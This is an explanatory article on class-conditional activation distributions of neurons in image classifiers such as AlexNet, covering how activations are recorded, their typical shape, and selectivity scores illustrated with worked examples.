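# Class-conditional activation distributions of neurons in image classifiers

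## What is a class-conditional activation distribution, and how is it collected?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "monarch butterfly". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for every image. A neuron's class-conditional activation distribution is the spread of its activations over the images of one class. Comparing these distributions shows whether a neuron's activation tends to be higher for buses than for butterflies, by how much, and how far the two distributions overlap. Researchers collect them to find out what individual neurons respond to. Most of the founding experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and papers from 2026 still record activations in much the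 same way.

### Layers, channels and neurons

Much of the work on single neurons uses AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. Its first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small templates across its input and computes how well each template matches the patch beneath it at every position. AlexNet's first layer has 96 templates of 11 by 11 pixels, which move four pixels at a time. The match scores for one template form a grid called a feature map, and the template and its map together form a channel.

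The layer then applies an activation function to every number in the grid, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Pooling layers between convolutional layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small window. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) still describes convolutional networks in these terms. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 neurons each, and fc8 has 1,000, one for each class.

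Training adjusts the weights of all these layers until the outputs match the labels. AlexNet has about 60 million weights and similar parameters (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). Each neuron in fc8, the output layer, has a class by design, which is why Leavitt and Morcos (2020) left that layer out of their analysis in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Neurons in the hidden layers, those between input and output, have no assigned class, so what they respond to has to be measured. What they respond to can matter even when the classifier is right. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that correctly recognises the tench, a yellow-brown fish, and found that the prediction depended partly on a feature for hands holding a fish.

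What counts as a neuron is obvious in a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, the whole channel counts as one neuron, because the same template produces every number in its map. Many papers use "unit" for both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) is one of them, and its definition includes any single number computed from the input. A neuron's activation, written a(x), is the number it outputs for one image x.

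### From images to distributions

Suppose that the experimenter has a probe dataset, i.e. a set of labelled images on which to record activations. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, define a neuron's activation distribution as the set of values a(x) over all images x in the probe dataset. Keeping only the images with label c gives the class-conditional distribution, p(a | c). Its average is the class mean,

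μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σ a(x), summed over the N_c images of class c,

and the list of class means, one for each class, is the neuron's class profile. The profile is much smaller than the distributions and loses their shape: two classes can have the same mean although one gives a steady moderate activation and the other a mixture of zeros and very high values.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) probably give the fullest account of recording these activations, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They cropped the roughly 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet's 2012 edition to a standard size, ran them through a pretrained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They then ran these images through the network again and saved the activations of layers conv5, fc6 and fc7 to files.

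A fully connected layer produces one number per neuron for each image. A convolutional layer produces a map per neuron, which a summary function reduces to a single number. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) calls this function g and uses the mean over all positions, though any function that returns one number would work. The results form a table with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. At the scale of Gale and colleagues' study, the table for fc6 alone would have nearly three billion cells, and for lack of time they analysed 2,738 of the layer's 4,096 neurons.

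One then groups the rows by label, and the entries of one column within a group are a sample from p(a | c). *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) similarly uses a separate matrix for each class and a histogram for each column, but it treats every position in a feature map as a separate neuron. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) compared a neuron's histogram over all faces with its histograms over individual people. About half of the activations over all faces were at or near zero. For photographs of one person, some neurons were active nearly every time and others almost never.

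A jitterplot shows small groups of images that a histogram hides in low bars. It plots one point per image, with the activation on the horizontal axis and an arbitrary height to keep the points apart. Gale and colleagues take it from a 1995 paper by Berkeley and others. Their example is neuron 1199 of fc6, which responds to monarch butterflies more than to most things. Black diamonds mark the 1,241 butterfly images, and grey circles mark all the rest. Activations for the butterfly images range from 0 to the maximum of 95, with a mean of 39.2. The plot also shows that 72 of these images have an activation of exactly zero, which can't be inferred from the mean.

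Other papers separate a neuron's activations by class from the start. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) averaged each neuron's activations within each class to group similar neurons, because working with the raw activations of millions of images took too long. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, begin their search for a neuron's meaning with its activations on 50 ImageNet validation images from each of 1,000 classes, and score each class by its mean activation. Park, Hohman and Chau (2019), in *NeuralDivergence*, built a tool that draws each neuron's activation distributions for chosen classes.

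### Choices that change the distribution

Each of these steps affects the resulting distribution, and for convolutional layers the choice of summary function matters a great deal. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, point out that the maximum of a map reflects the peak strength of a feature and the mean reflects its amount. Suppose a map has 100 positions. One image produces an activation of 50 at a single position and zero elsewhere, and another produces 0.5 everywhere. Both have a mean of 0.5, but their maxima are 50 and 0.5. A channel that matches a small object can therefore separate two classes clearly when summarized by its maximum but hardly at all when summarized by its mean. The weakness of the maximum is that one small, strongly matching spot decides the value for the whole image. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest recording the standard deviation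 along with the mean, which distinguishes the two images above.

The mean is nevertheless the usual choice. Leavitt and Morcos use it, as do Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, and it is the default in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023). A few methods don't reduce the map at all. *Visual DNA* (2023) counts every position of the map in the histogram, and *DUNE* (2026) indexes activations by image and position, so one image can appear several times among the strongest activations. This keeps information that pooling destroys, but the class label applies to the whole image, so a photograph of a bus also adds values from the sky and the road to the bus distribution.

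Whether activations are recorded before or after the ReLU also matters. After the ReLU, all negative values have become zero, so the distribution usually has a spike at zero. Before it, the negative values are still visible, but averaging over a map can mislead because positive and negative values cancel. A map with the values 4 and −4 has mean 0 before the ReLU and mean 2 after it. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) describes an edge filter whose responses, when averaged over the whole map without a nonlinearity, cancel everywhere except at the border, so the average no longer reflects the edges. Leavitt and Morcos average after the nonlinearity. With ReLU, this also keeps every class mean at zero or above, which is necessary for their selectivity index to stay between 0 and 1.

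The choice of images matters because networks can memorise their training data. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and the networks still reached nearly perfect accuracy on those images. A gap between two classes on training images may therefore be partly due to memorisation, and both Morcos and colleagues and Leavitt and Morcos computed their class means on test images. The training set has the advantage of size. Oikarinen and colleagues add that an explanation of a neuron should be tested on different images from those that suggested it.

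Changing the probe dataset can greatly change the label a neuron receives. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labelled the same neurons twice, once with the dataset ADE20k and once with Pascal, using Network Dissection, a method that matches a neuron's activation maps to annotated regions of images. Of 123 strongly activated neurons, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both of their labels, so most of the differences can't be explained by neurons responding to several things. The experiment concerned annotated concepts, not class distributions, but a class profile has the same weakness because it can only rank the classes in the probe dataset.

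Gale and colleagues kept only correctly classified images, which removed more than four in ten. The discarded images are probably less typical or show objects that are hard to see, so the filter should make classes look better separated than they are. The 72 butterfly images with zero activation are more striking because the network recognised every one of them.

The number of images per class determines how precisely a class's activation distribution can be estimated. The butterfly mean of neuron fc6.1199 is 39.2 ± 0.6 over 1,241 images. If the ± is a standard error, as the range from 0 to 95 suggests, individual activations have a standard deviation of about 21. The 50 images per class in the ImageNet validation set would then give the mean a standard error of about 3. Only about three of those 50 butterfly images would have zero activation, too few to say much about that group. The highest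 of 1,000 such class means is also likely to be an overestimate, because which class ranks first depends partly on chance. Zaigrajew and colleagues use the five highest classes only as a starting point, add five random ones, and score all ten again on generated images.

Finally, neurons differ in scale. One may range from 0 to 1 and its neighbour from 0 to 10, and later layers can undo the difference through their weights. This does not affect comparisons between classes within a single neuron. To compare neurons, Bäuerle and colleagues divide each neuron's activations by their largest absolute value.

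### Origins in single-cell recording

The method comes from neuroscience, where physiologists have long presented stimuli to an animal and recorded how a single nerve cell fires. In the best-known case, Hubel and Wiesel showed in 1959 that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place in the field of view. Later studies condensed such recordings into selectivity indices, e.g. for the orientation and direction of moving patterns in the visual cortex of macaques (De Valois and colleagues, 1982), and Morcos and colleagues modelled their index for image classes on these. Physiologists can test only a small number of stimuli. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, recall the human neuron that responded selectively to images of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown about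 100 images, and by a later estimate another 50 to 150 images would have activated the same cell. The problem is smaller in a network, where one can record every neuron on a million images, but Ji and colleagues warn that a probe dataset's limited coverage of possible images can still bias conclusions about a neuron.

### Top images and synthetic images

Most people who want to know what a neuron responds to look only at the images that activate it most, or at a summary of them. For example, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) combines a neuron's top images into one weighted average. These images come from the extreme right end of the neuron's activation distribution. Gale and colleagues inspected the top 60 images for each neuron, which were fewer than one in 10,000 of their images, and the other activations did not affect the interpretation.

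Activation maximisation needs no probe dataset. It searches for the image x* that maximises a(x). The basic version, described in *PCACE* (2021), starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation. The result is often a noisy pattern that nobody can interpret, so later versions search only among images that a separate image generator can produce. Gale and colleagues used one of these to make 100 images per neuron, with 200 optimisation steps for each. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe newer variants that adjust the text prompt of an image generator instead. A synthetic image can reveal a preference that no photograph in the dataset brings out, but it does not show how often real images of any class come near that activation.

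## What do these distributions look like in real networks?

After a ReLU, a neuron's activations typically form a tall spike at exactly zero and a long tail to the right. Most of the activations above zero are small, and a few are very large. In the face-recognition network described above, activations were concentrated at and near zero. The spike is less sharp in convolutional layers because the average over a map is exactly zero only if the template matches nowhere in the image. An image without the neuron's feature (the colour, texture or object part it responds to) often has a small positive average instead.

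The distributions for different classes usually have the same two parts, a spike and a tail, in different proportions. A class that the neuron responds to strongly has more of its images in the tail and fewer in the spike, but it nearly always has some in the spike, and other classes have a few images far out in the tail. The distributions therefore overlap even when their means are far apart.

### A mixture of two distributions

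A simple model accounts for this shape. Suppose that a neuron responds to one feature and that every image either contains this feature or doesn't. Then

p(a | c) = q(c) · f_on(a) + (1 − q(c)) · f_off(a),

where q(c) is the share of the images in class c that contain the feature, f_on is the distribution of activations for images with the feature, and f_off is the distribution for images without it. Both f_on and f_off are the same for every class, so classes differ only in q(c).

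Take a neuron that responds to red surfaces, with invented numbers. Without red in the image, 80% of activations are zero and the mean is 1. With red, 5% are zero and the mean is 38. Suppose that 90% of strawberry images contain red, and 10% of lemon images do, perhaps because of a red bowl. For strawberries this gives

share of zeros = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125
class mean = 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 1 = 34.3

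and for lemons 72.5% zeros and a mean of 4.7. One strawberry image in eight gives zero, although the neuron clearly prefers strawberries to lemons. Nearly two thirds of these zeros (0.08 out of 0.125) come from images with no red in them. The rest come from images where the red is, say, too small or too dark to activate the neuron. Conversely, a lemon in a red bowl can produce the same activation as a ripe strawberry.

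*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In one intermediate layer, the neuron most relevant to strawberries detects red objects, and the next three detect dots, bumps and roughly triangular natural shapes. The red neuron doesn't respond to unripe strawberries or greyscale photographs of strawberries, and the network often misclassifies these images. The 72 butterfly images that gave zero in neuron fc6.1199 may also have lacked the feature it detects, but the network had enough other evidence to recognise the butterfly.

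In the mixture model, the class mean depends on q(c) alone. If m_on and m_off are the means of the two component distributions, then

μ_c = m_off + q(c) · (m_on − m_off),

which is 1 + 37 · q(c) in the example. The class profile of the red neuron therefore ranks classes by how often they contain something red. Strawberries may well come first without the neuron having anything to do with strawberries as such.

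In real networks, a strawberry that fills the frame will probably activate the red neuron more than one on top of a cake, so f_on varies from class to class. A class can also contain several kinds of image, such as cut and whole apples, which Alsallakh and colleagues call latent subclasses. q(c) is then an average over these subclasses, and the share may be close to 1 in one subclass and close to 0 in another.

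### From early to late layers

Neurons in later layers tend to favour fewer classes. Morcos and colleagues measured this with their selectivity index, which is 0 for a neuron with the same average activation in every class and 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class. They tested an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Selectivity increased with depth in both. It also depends on training choices such as batch normalisation, which lowers it.

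In the mixture model, a possible reason is that early neurons respond to features like edges or patches of colour, which occur in images of almost every class, so q(c) hardly varies. Later layers combine these simple features into rarer ones, such as a dog's head, so q(c) is high for a few classes and near zero for the rest.

Early layers may still contain a good deal of information about broad groups of classes. Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that even early layers separated high-level groups nearly as well as the output layer did. They also found that the class profiles of early neurons settled within the first two passes through the training images, while those of neurons in deeper layers took longer. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*, object that the early layers of many larger, modern networks detect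 basic features and don't classify anything. Both claims could be true, since a classifier that combines hundreds of weakly selective neurons can separate animals from vehicles even if no single neuron does.

The trend also has exceptions. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) trained the same small network on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. Classes became easier to separate towards the output, but some early neurons in the clothing network already favoured particular classes. More than twice as many neurons were most selective for one class as for another. The neurons most selective for a class were not always the most active for it. A neuron can be very selective without being very active if it has a small activation for one class and almost none for the others.

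*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured activation rates, or how often neurons are active for images of each class, in a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, which is a vision transformer. Both networks were trained from random weights to reproduce the outputs of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. After training, the average activation rate was close to zero for most classes and high for only a few. With random weights, the same networks had fewer classes near zero. Neither network is an ordinary classifier, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers, but it shows that training can make activation rates very uneven.

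Zhang and colleagues also proved that this unevenness arises in a simplified case, a two-layer ReLU network that learns to tell two classes apart. Random initial weights make some neurons respond slightly more to one class. Training increases this difference until a sizeable share of neurons are active for nearly every image of one class and almost none of the other.

As a side effect, a neuron can also learn to respond to features that don't help distinguish the classes. Suppose that blue sky is equally common behind birds and aeroplanes. For a neuron that favours birds, each bird image that activates it shifts its weights towards the sky, and each aeroplane image that activates it shifts them away. These effects cancel while the neuron is active equally often for both classes. Once it is mostly inactive for aeroplanes, the bird images have the larger effect, and the neuron comes to respond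 partly to sky. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination, and they proved that it does not occur without the ReLU.

Contamination also causes some zero activations in the preferred class. If a bird appears against an unusual background, the neuron's input can fall below zero even though the bird is plainly visible. In the networks trained to imitate CLIP, neurons became less selective on images that differed systematically from the training images, as one would expect if backgrounds contribute to their activations.

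### The last hidden layer

In the last hidden layer, the link between activations and classes is more direct because the output layer computes the class scores from these activations. Let h be the vector of all activations in this layer for one image, and let w_i be the vector of weights that lead from the layer to class i. Leaving out constant terms, the score for class i is

s_i = w_i · h = |w_i| · |h| · cos θ_i,

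where θ_i is the angle between the two vectors. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). Training rewards a high probability for the correct class, so it tends to turn the activations for images of class i towards w_i.

Seo, Lee and Kwak (2021), in *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks*, derive a model of the class-conditional distribution from this. They divide h by its length, which leaves only its direction u, and assume that the directions within class i follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution:

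p(u | i) = C(κ) · exp(κ · m_i · u).

Here m_i is the direction of w_i, κ determines how tightly the directions cluster around m_i, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. The distribution resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. If all classes are equally common and have the same κ, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of class i as exp(κ · m_i · u) / Σ_j exp(κ · m_j · u), which has the same form as the softmax. One can therefore approximate the distribution of every class from the output weights alone.

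This match doesn't prove the model, because other distributions of activations would lead to the same class probabilities. The direct evidence is also limited. Seo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with only two neurons in the last hidden layer, so that they could plot the directions on a circle. The directions fitted the model poorly early in training. Later they grouped by class and, judging by eye, followed the predicted curves.

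They also tested whether direction alone is enough for classification by removing the lengths of both the activation vectors and the weight vectors in nine ImageNet networks. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% for ResNet-50 and from 79.3% to 78.9% for the larger ResNeXt-101. This supports ignoring length, but it does not test the shape of the distribution.

A more practical test used the model to train a small network with the help of a larger one. The usual method trains the small network to imitate the large one's predictions on images. Seo and colleagues instead drew artificial activations from each class's von Mises-Fisher distribution, fed them to the large network's output layer, and used the average predictions as targets. On CIFAR-100, the small network reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 73.3% from labels alone and 74.9% with the usual method. The artificial activations evidently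 preserve much of what the large network has learned about which classes resemble each other.

The model is less useful for a single neuron. If h is normalized to unit length and κ is the same for every class, the model implies that the neuron's class means are proportional to its weights to the classes, so one could infer the class profile from the weights. But it can't reproduce the spike at zero. A von Mises-Fisher distribution gives some probability to every direction, including those with negative values, whereas the last hidden layer of a ResNet has no negative activations because it averages the outputs of a ReLU.

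If training continues for long enough, the distributions in this layer also become narrower. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) followed networks past the point where they classify almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall after that point, and as it does, the activations for each class contract around their class mean. This is the main part of what researchers call neural collapse. The paper tracks it with the quantity

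Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Σ_W is the covariance of activations within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks a pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse), Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and C is the number of classes. For a single neuron, leaving out C, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. If the class means have a standard deviation of 10 and the images within each class have one of 5, the ratio is 25/100 = 0.25. If the spread within classes shrinks to 1, the ratio falls to 0.01.

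Three other regularities accompany the contraction. The class means become evenly spread around their common centre, the output weights line up with the centred class means, and the network comes to pick the class whose mean is nearest. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) still describes them in much the same way. The alignment between weights and class means fits Seo and colleagues' assumption that activations cluster around the weights, and the contraction corresponds to an increasing κ.

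Under full collapse, p(a | c) for a neuron in this layer would be a single spike at the class mean, and the class profile would fully describe the distribution. Real networks usually don't collapse fully. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), exact collapse occurs in idealised models, but in practice activations in the deepest layer still vary within each class, though less than in the intermediate layers. This contraction was measured on training images. Distributions from test images are probably wider, since training never pulled their activations towards the class means.

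### Viewing many neurons and classes at once

A histogram can show only one neuron and a few classes at a time. Alsallakh and colleagues built a viewer called Blocks that includes a response map. Each row of the map is a class, each column is a neuron, and the colour shows the class mean, so a column is a class profile. For convolutional layers, a column is several pixels wide and keeps some of the positions in the feature map separate. Related classes are next to each other, so a neuron that responds to a whole group appears as a bright block.

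The user can sort the neurons by how well they single out a group of classes G, using the ratio

R_G = (lower quartile of activations in G) / (upper quartile of activations outside G).

A value above 1 means that at least three quarters of the group's images exceed a level that three quarters of all other images stay below. Because the ratio uses quartiles, it is insensitive to a few extreme images, but also to zeros that make up less than a quarter of the group.

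Alsallakh and colleagues used this sorting to find neurons in inception-6, a late layer of GoogLeNet, that separate wheeled vehicles from other classes. No neuron in inception-1, an early layer, did so. Some of the vehicle neurons also responded strongly to mammals, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to pose features the two groups share.

The response map shows only class means, whereas the heatmap in ChannelExplorer shows each image separately. Its rows are neurons and its columns are images, grouped by class. A neuron that responds to every image of a class appears as an unbroken dark stripe across that class, and a neuron that responds to only some of the images appears as a patchy stripe. In the late layer mixed10 of the classifier InceptionV3, two neurons had clear stripes for tiger sharks, though the heatmap showed only 25 images from five classes. The views become hard to read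 beyond about 100 images per class.

ChannelExplorer computes its colours from a layer's output before the ReLU. By default, it adds up the absolute values that exceed a threshold, so a strongly negative map can look dark even though the ReLU would turn it into zeros.

The tool is useful for finding groups within a class. When Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded images of ImageNet's ox class, musk oxen and bulls formed separate clusters in mixed10, the last convolutional layer, so the network had probably not fully collapsed. They also found two clusters in 50 images of the class "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat. One cluster consisted of tigers with the wrong label, and the heatmap showed different stripes for the two groups. Some of a neuron's zero activations in its preferred class may therefore be correct responses to mislabeled images.

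## How is a distribution turned into a selectivity score?

A layer of 4,096 neurons in a 1,000-class classifier has about four million class-conditional distributions, far too many to inspect. Researchers therefore reduce each neuron's distributions to a selectivity score, a single number for how strongly the neuron favours one class or a few. The scores differ mainly in which property of the distributions they are computed from: the class means, the labels of the images that activate the neuron most strongly, how often the neuron is active in each class, or how well a threshold on the activation separates one class from the rest.

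The differences are easiest to see on invented neurons. Take a probe dataset with four classes of 100 images each.

- Neuron A outputs 10 on 80 of the images in class 1, and 0 on all other images.
- Neuron B outputs 10 on 80 of the images in class 1 and 80 of those in class 2, and 0 on all other images.
- Neuron C outputs 8 on every image in class 1, and 0 on all other images.

Neurons A and C have the same class profile, (8, 0, 0, 0), even though C separates class 1 perfectly and A misses a fifth of it. Neuron B's profile is (8, 8, 0, 0).

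### Class means

The best-known score is the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. Gale and colleagues call it CCMAS, short for class-conditional mean activation selectivity. As long as no activation is negative, it runs from 0 (equal class means) to 1 (activity for one class only). The scale is not linear in the ratio of the means. An index of 0.5 means that the highest class mean is 3 times the mean of the rest, 0.8 means 9 times, and 0.9 means 19 times.

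For A, the index is (8 − 0)/(8 + 0) = 1. For B, μ_rest is (8 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2.67, so the index is 5.33/10.67 = 0.5. For C, it is 1 again. The index depends only on the class means, so it doesn't distinguish A from C.

A neuron that is never active would give 0/0, so Leavitt and Morcos add 10⁻⁷ to the denominator, which gives such a neuron an index of 0. They chose this index partly because it is differentiable, so one can train a network to raise or lower it. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies the same formula to image encoders trained without labels.

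An index near 1 doesn't mean that the neuron favours only one class, particularly when there are many classes. Suppose that k out of C classes share the same positive mean and all others have a mean of zero. Then

SI = (C − k) / (C + k − 2).

With four classes and k = 2, this gives 0.5 for B. With 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds equally to two of them scores 0.998, and one that responds equally to 100 of them scores 0.82. The index falls to 0.5 only when the neuron responds to a third of all classes, because μ_rest averages over 999 classes and a few high means hardly change it.

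This happens in real networks too. Gale and colleagues also computed the index with the second-highest class in place of the highest. In layer fc7 of AlexNet, the index averaged 0.848 for the highest class and 0.831 for the second-highest. One neuron in that layer scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

Conversely, a neuron whose mean activation differs slightly across many classes would get a low selectivity index, although it carries some information about every class. Morcos and colleagues note this and, for this reason, repeated their experiments with mutual information.

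Other scores divide the difference in means by the spread of the activations. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which selects neurons in a model that processes images and text, uses Cohen's d among other measures:

d = (μ_c − μ_ref) / s,

where μ_ref is the mean of a neutral reference class and s is the pooled standard deviation of the two classes. With class 3 as the reference, A has standard deviations of 4 and 0, which pool to 2.83, so d = 8/2.83 = 2.83. For C there is no spread at all and d is infinite, so this score does separate the two. It has no upper limit, though, and depends on the reference. For B, d is 2.83 with class 3 as the reference and 0 with class 2.

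### Labels of the strongest images

Precision uses only the highest activations in the distribution. The usual version goes back to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which studied two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Paid raters saw the 60 images that activated a neuron most, cropped to the region responsible. They named a common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless work, Zhou and colleagues included three images with strongly negative scores, which raters had to reject before submitting.

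The neuron's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%, which later papers adopted as the threshold for calling a neuron an object detector.

Gale and colleagues replaced the raters with class labels:

precision = (largest number of images from one class among the top 60) / 60.

The two versions can give different scores. If a neuron in the scene network responds to lamps, its 60 strongest images may all contain lamps but come from bedrooms, offices and hotel rooms. Raters would give it a precision near 1, but its label-based precision would be low. A high score from raters therefore doesn't imply that the neuron favours a class. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) replaced the raters with a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether a neuron's strongest images and heatmaps share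 one coherent feature.

A and C both have a precision of 1 because each ranks at least 80 images of class 1 ahead of all others. B has 160 images tied at 10, and a random 60 of them would come about equally from classes 1 and 2, giving a precision of about 0.5.

A neuron's precision can depend on how many top images are selected. Leavitt and Morcos select as many as there are images in a class, so the precision for a class equals its recall. With fewer images, precision doesn't show how many images of the class the neuron misses. Selecting 100 images instead of 60 leaves C's precision at 1 but lowers A's to about 0.81, because 20 of A's top 100 images have an activation of zero.

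The index in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* counts how many classes appear among the strongest images. It gives each of the top N images a weight, its activation divided by the neuron's maximum, and computes the share of the total weight that belongs to each class:

f_c = (sum of weights of images in class c) / (sum of all N weights).

M is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen threshold th, and the index is

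γ = (N − M) / (N − 1).

The score equals 1 if a single class is enough to reach the threshold th, and 0 if every image comes from a different class. The paper uses each neuron's top N = 100 images and sets th = 1, so every class with any weight counts. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier similar to AlexNet, more than half the neurons scored above 0.6, meaning their top 100 images came from fewer than about 40 classes. For about a fifth of the neurons, the images came from fewer than 20 classes. In the third layer, only about 5% of neurons were fairly selective.

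With th = 1, a class with one image counts as much as a class with many. If 61 of the 100 images show ladybirds and the other 39 come from 39 different classes, M is 40 and γ is 0.61. A neuron whose images are spread evenly over 40 classes gets the same score. A lower threshold would separate the two, since at th = 0.6 the ladybird images alone would reach the threshold. The index also needs many classes to be useful. With only four, M can't exceed 4, so γ never falls below 0.97, and B scores 0.99.

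### How often the neuron is active

One can also ignore the size of the activations and count how often they are positive. Let r_c be the activation rate for class c, the share of its images with an activation above zero. Dividing each rate by their sum gives numbers p_c that add up to 1, and their entropy is

H = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c.

The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active for only one class and log₂ C if it is equally active for all C classes, so a low value means high selectivity. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) applies this measure to an audio model, adapting it from one used to find language-specific neurons in language models. The calculation is the same for images.

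A has rates of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, so p = (1, 0, 0, 0) and H = 0. C again scores the same as A, because normalizing the rates removes the difference between 80% and 100%. B has p = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and H = 1 bit, out of a maximum of 2.

A neuron that is active on only one image has an entropy of 0, because all its activity falls in one class. Kawamura and colleagues therefore discard the 5% of neurons with the least activity before they rank the rest. They then take the 1 or 2% with the lowest entropy and keep only those with a high activation rate for the class in question.

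Entropy can be converted to a score that rises with selectivity, 1 − H/log₂ C, which runs from 0 to 1. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) computes this score for a CIFAR-10 classifier, using the class means instead of the rates. The score distinguishes neurons that prefer a few classes from neurons that prefer one much better than the class selectivity index does. With 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds equally to two classes and to no others has a score of 0.90 and an index of 0.998. For a neuron that responds equally to 100 classes, the values are 0.33 and 0.82.

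Rates work best for neurons whose activations are often exactly zero. In convolutional layers, the average over a feature map is rarely exactly zero, so nearly every image would count as active and H would be close to its maximum. A cutoff somewhat above zero avoids this, but the score then depends on the cutoff.

*FearCaut-Qwen* divides the activations into many bins and computes how uncertain the class remains within each bin. This score needs no cutoff, uses the whole distribution, and is closely related to mutual information. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) also used an entropy score, to choose neurons for closer study from 24,576 candidates in CLIP's vision encoder.

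### Thresholds

Another family of scores treats the neuron as a classifier for one class c. Choose a threshold θ and predict "class c" whenever the activation exceeds it. Then

recall(θ) = share of class c with a(x) > θ,
false-alarm rate(θ) = share of all other images with a(x) > θ,
informedness(θ) = recall(θ) − false-alarm rate(θ).

Informedness is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Gale and colleagues compute it for every class at every threshold and keep the highest value. For a given class, the highest value across thresholds equals the largest vertical gap between the cumulative activation distributions of that class and of all other images.

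For class 1 and any threshold between 0 and 8, neuron A has a recall of 0.8 and no false alarms, so its informedness is 0.8. B has the same recall, but 80 of the 300 other images exceed the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 0.27, so its informedness is 0.53. C has an informedness of 1, so the measure distinguishes all three neurons.

Gale and colleagues also use recall at perfect precision, the share of the class's images that activate the neuron more strongly than every image from other classes. It is 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. A neuron with a value of 1 is sometimes called a grandmother cell, after the hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The measure is strict, because a single mislabeled image with the highest activation reduces it to zero.

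The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes all thresholds at once. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The AUC equals the probability that a random image of the class activates the neuron more than a random image from outside the class, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no selectivity, and a value below 0.5 means the neuron is less active for the class than for the others. For class 1, A scores 0.9, B 0.77 and C 1.

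Informedness and AUC don't depend on how common the class is, so they can overstate a neuron's selectivity when the class is rare. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of 50 images each, a neuron that detects buses with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 has an informedness of 0.89. But 45 bus images and about 500 of the 49,950 other images exceed the threshold, so the neuron's precision is only 45/545 ≈ 0.08.

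Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores can be used to judge if a description fits a neuron. In one test they randomly removed half of the correct description's labels, and in the other they added extra labels. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and intersection over union. AUC and the plain difference in means failed, as did scoring only the images that activate the neuron most strongly.

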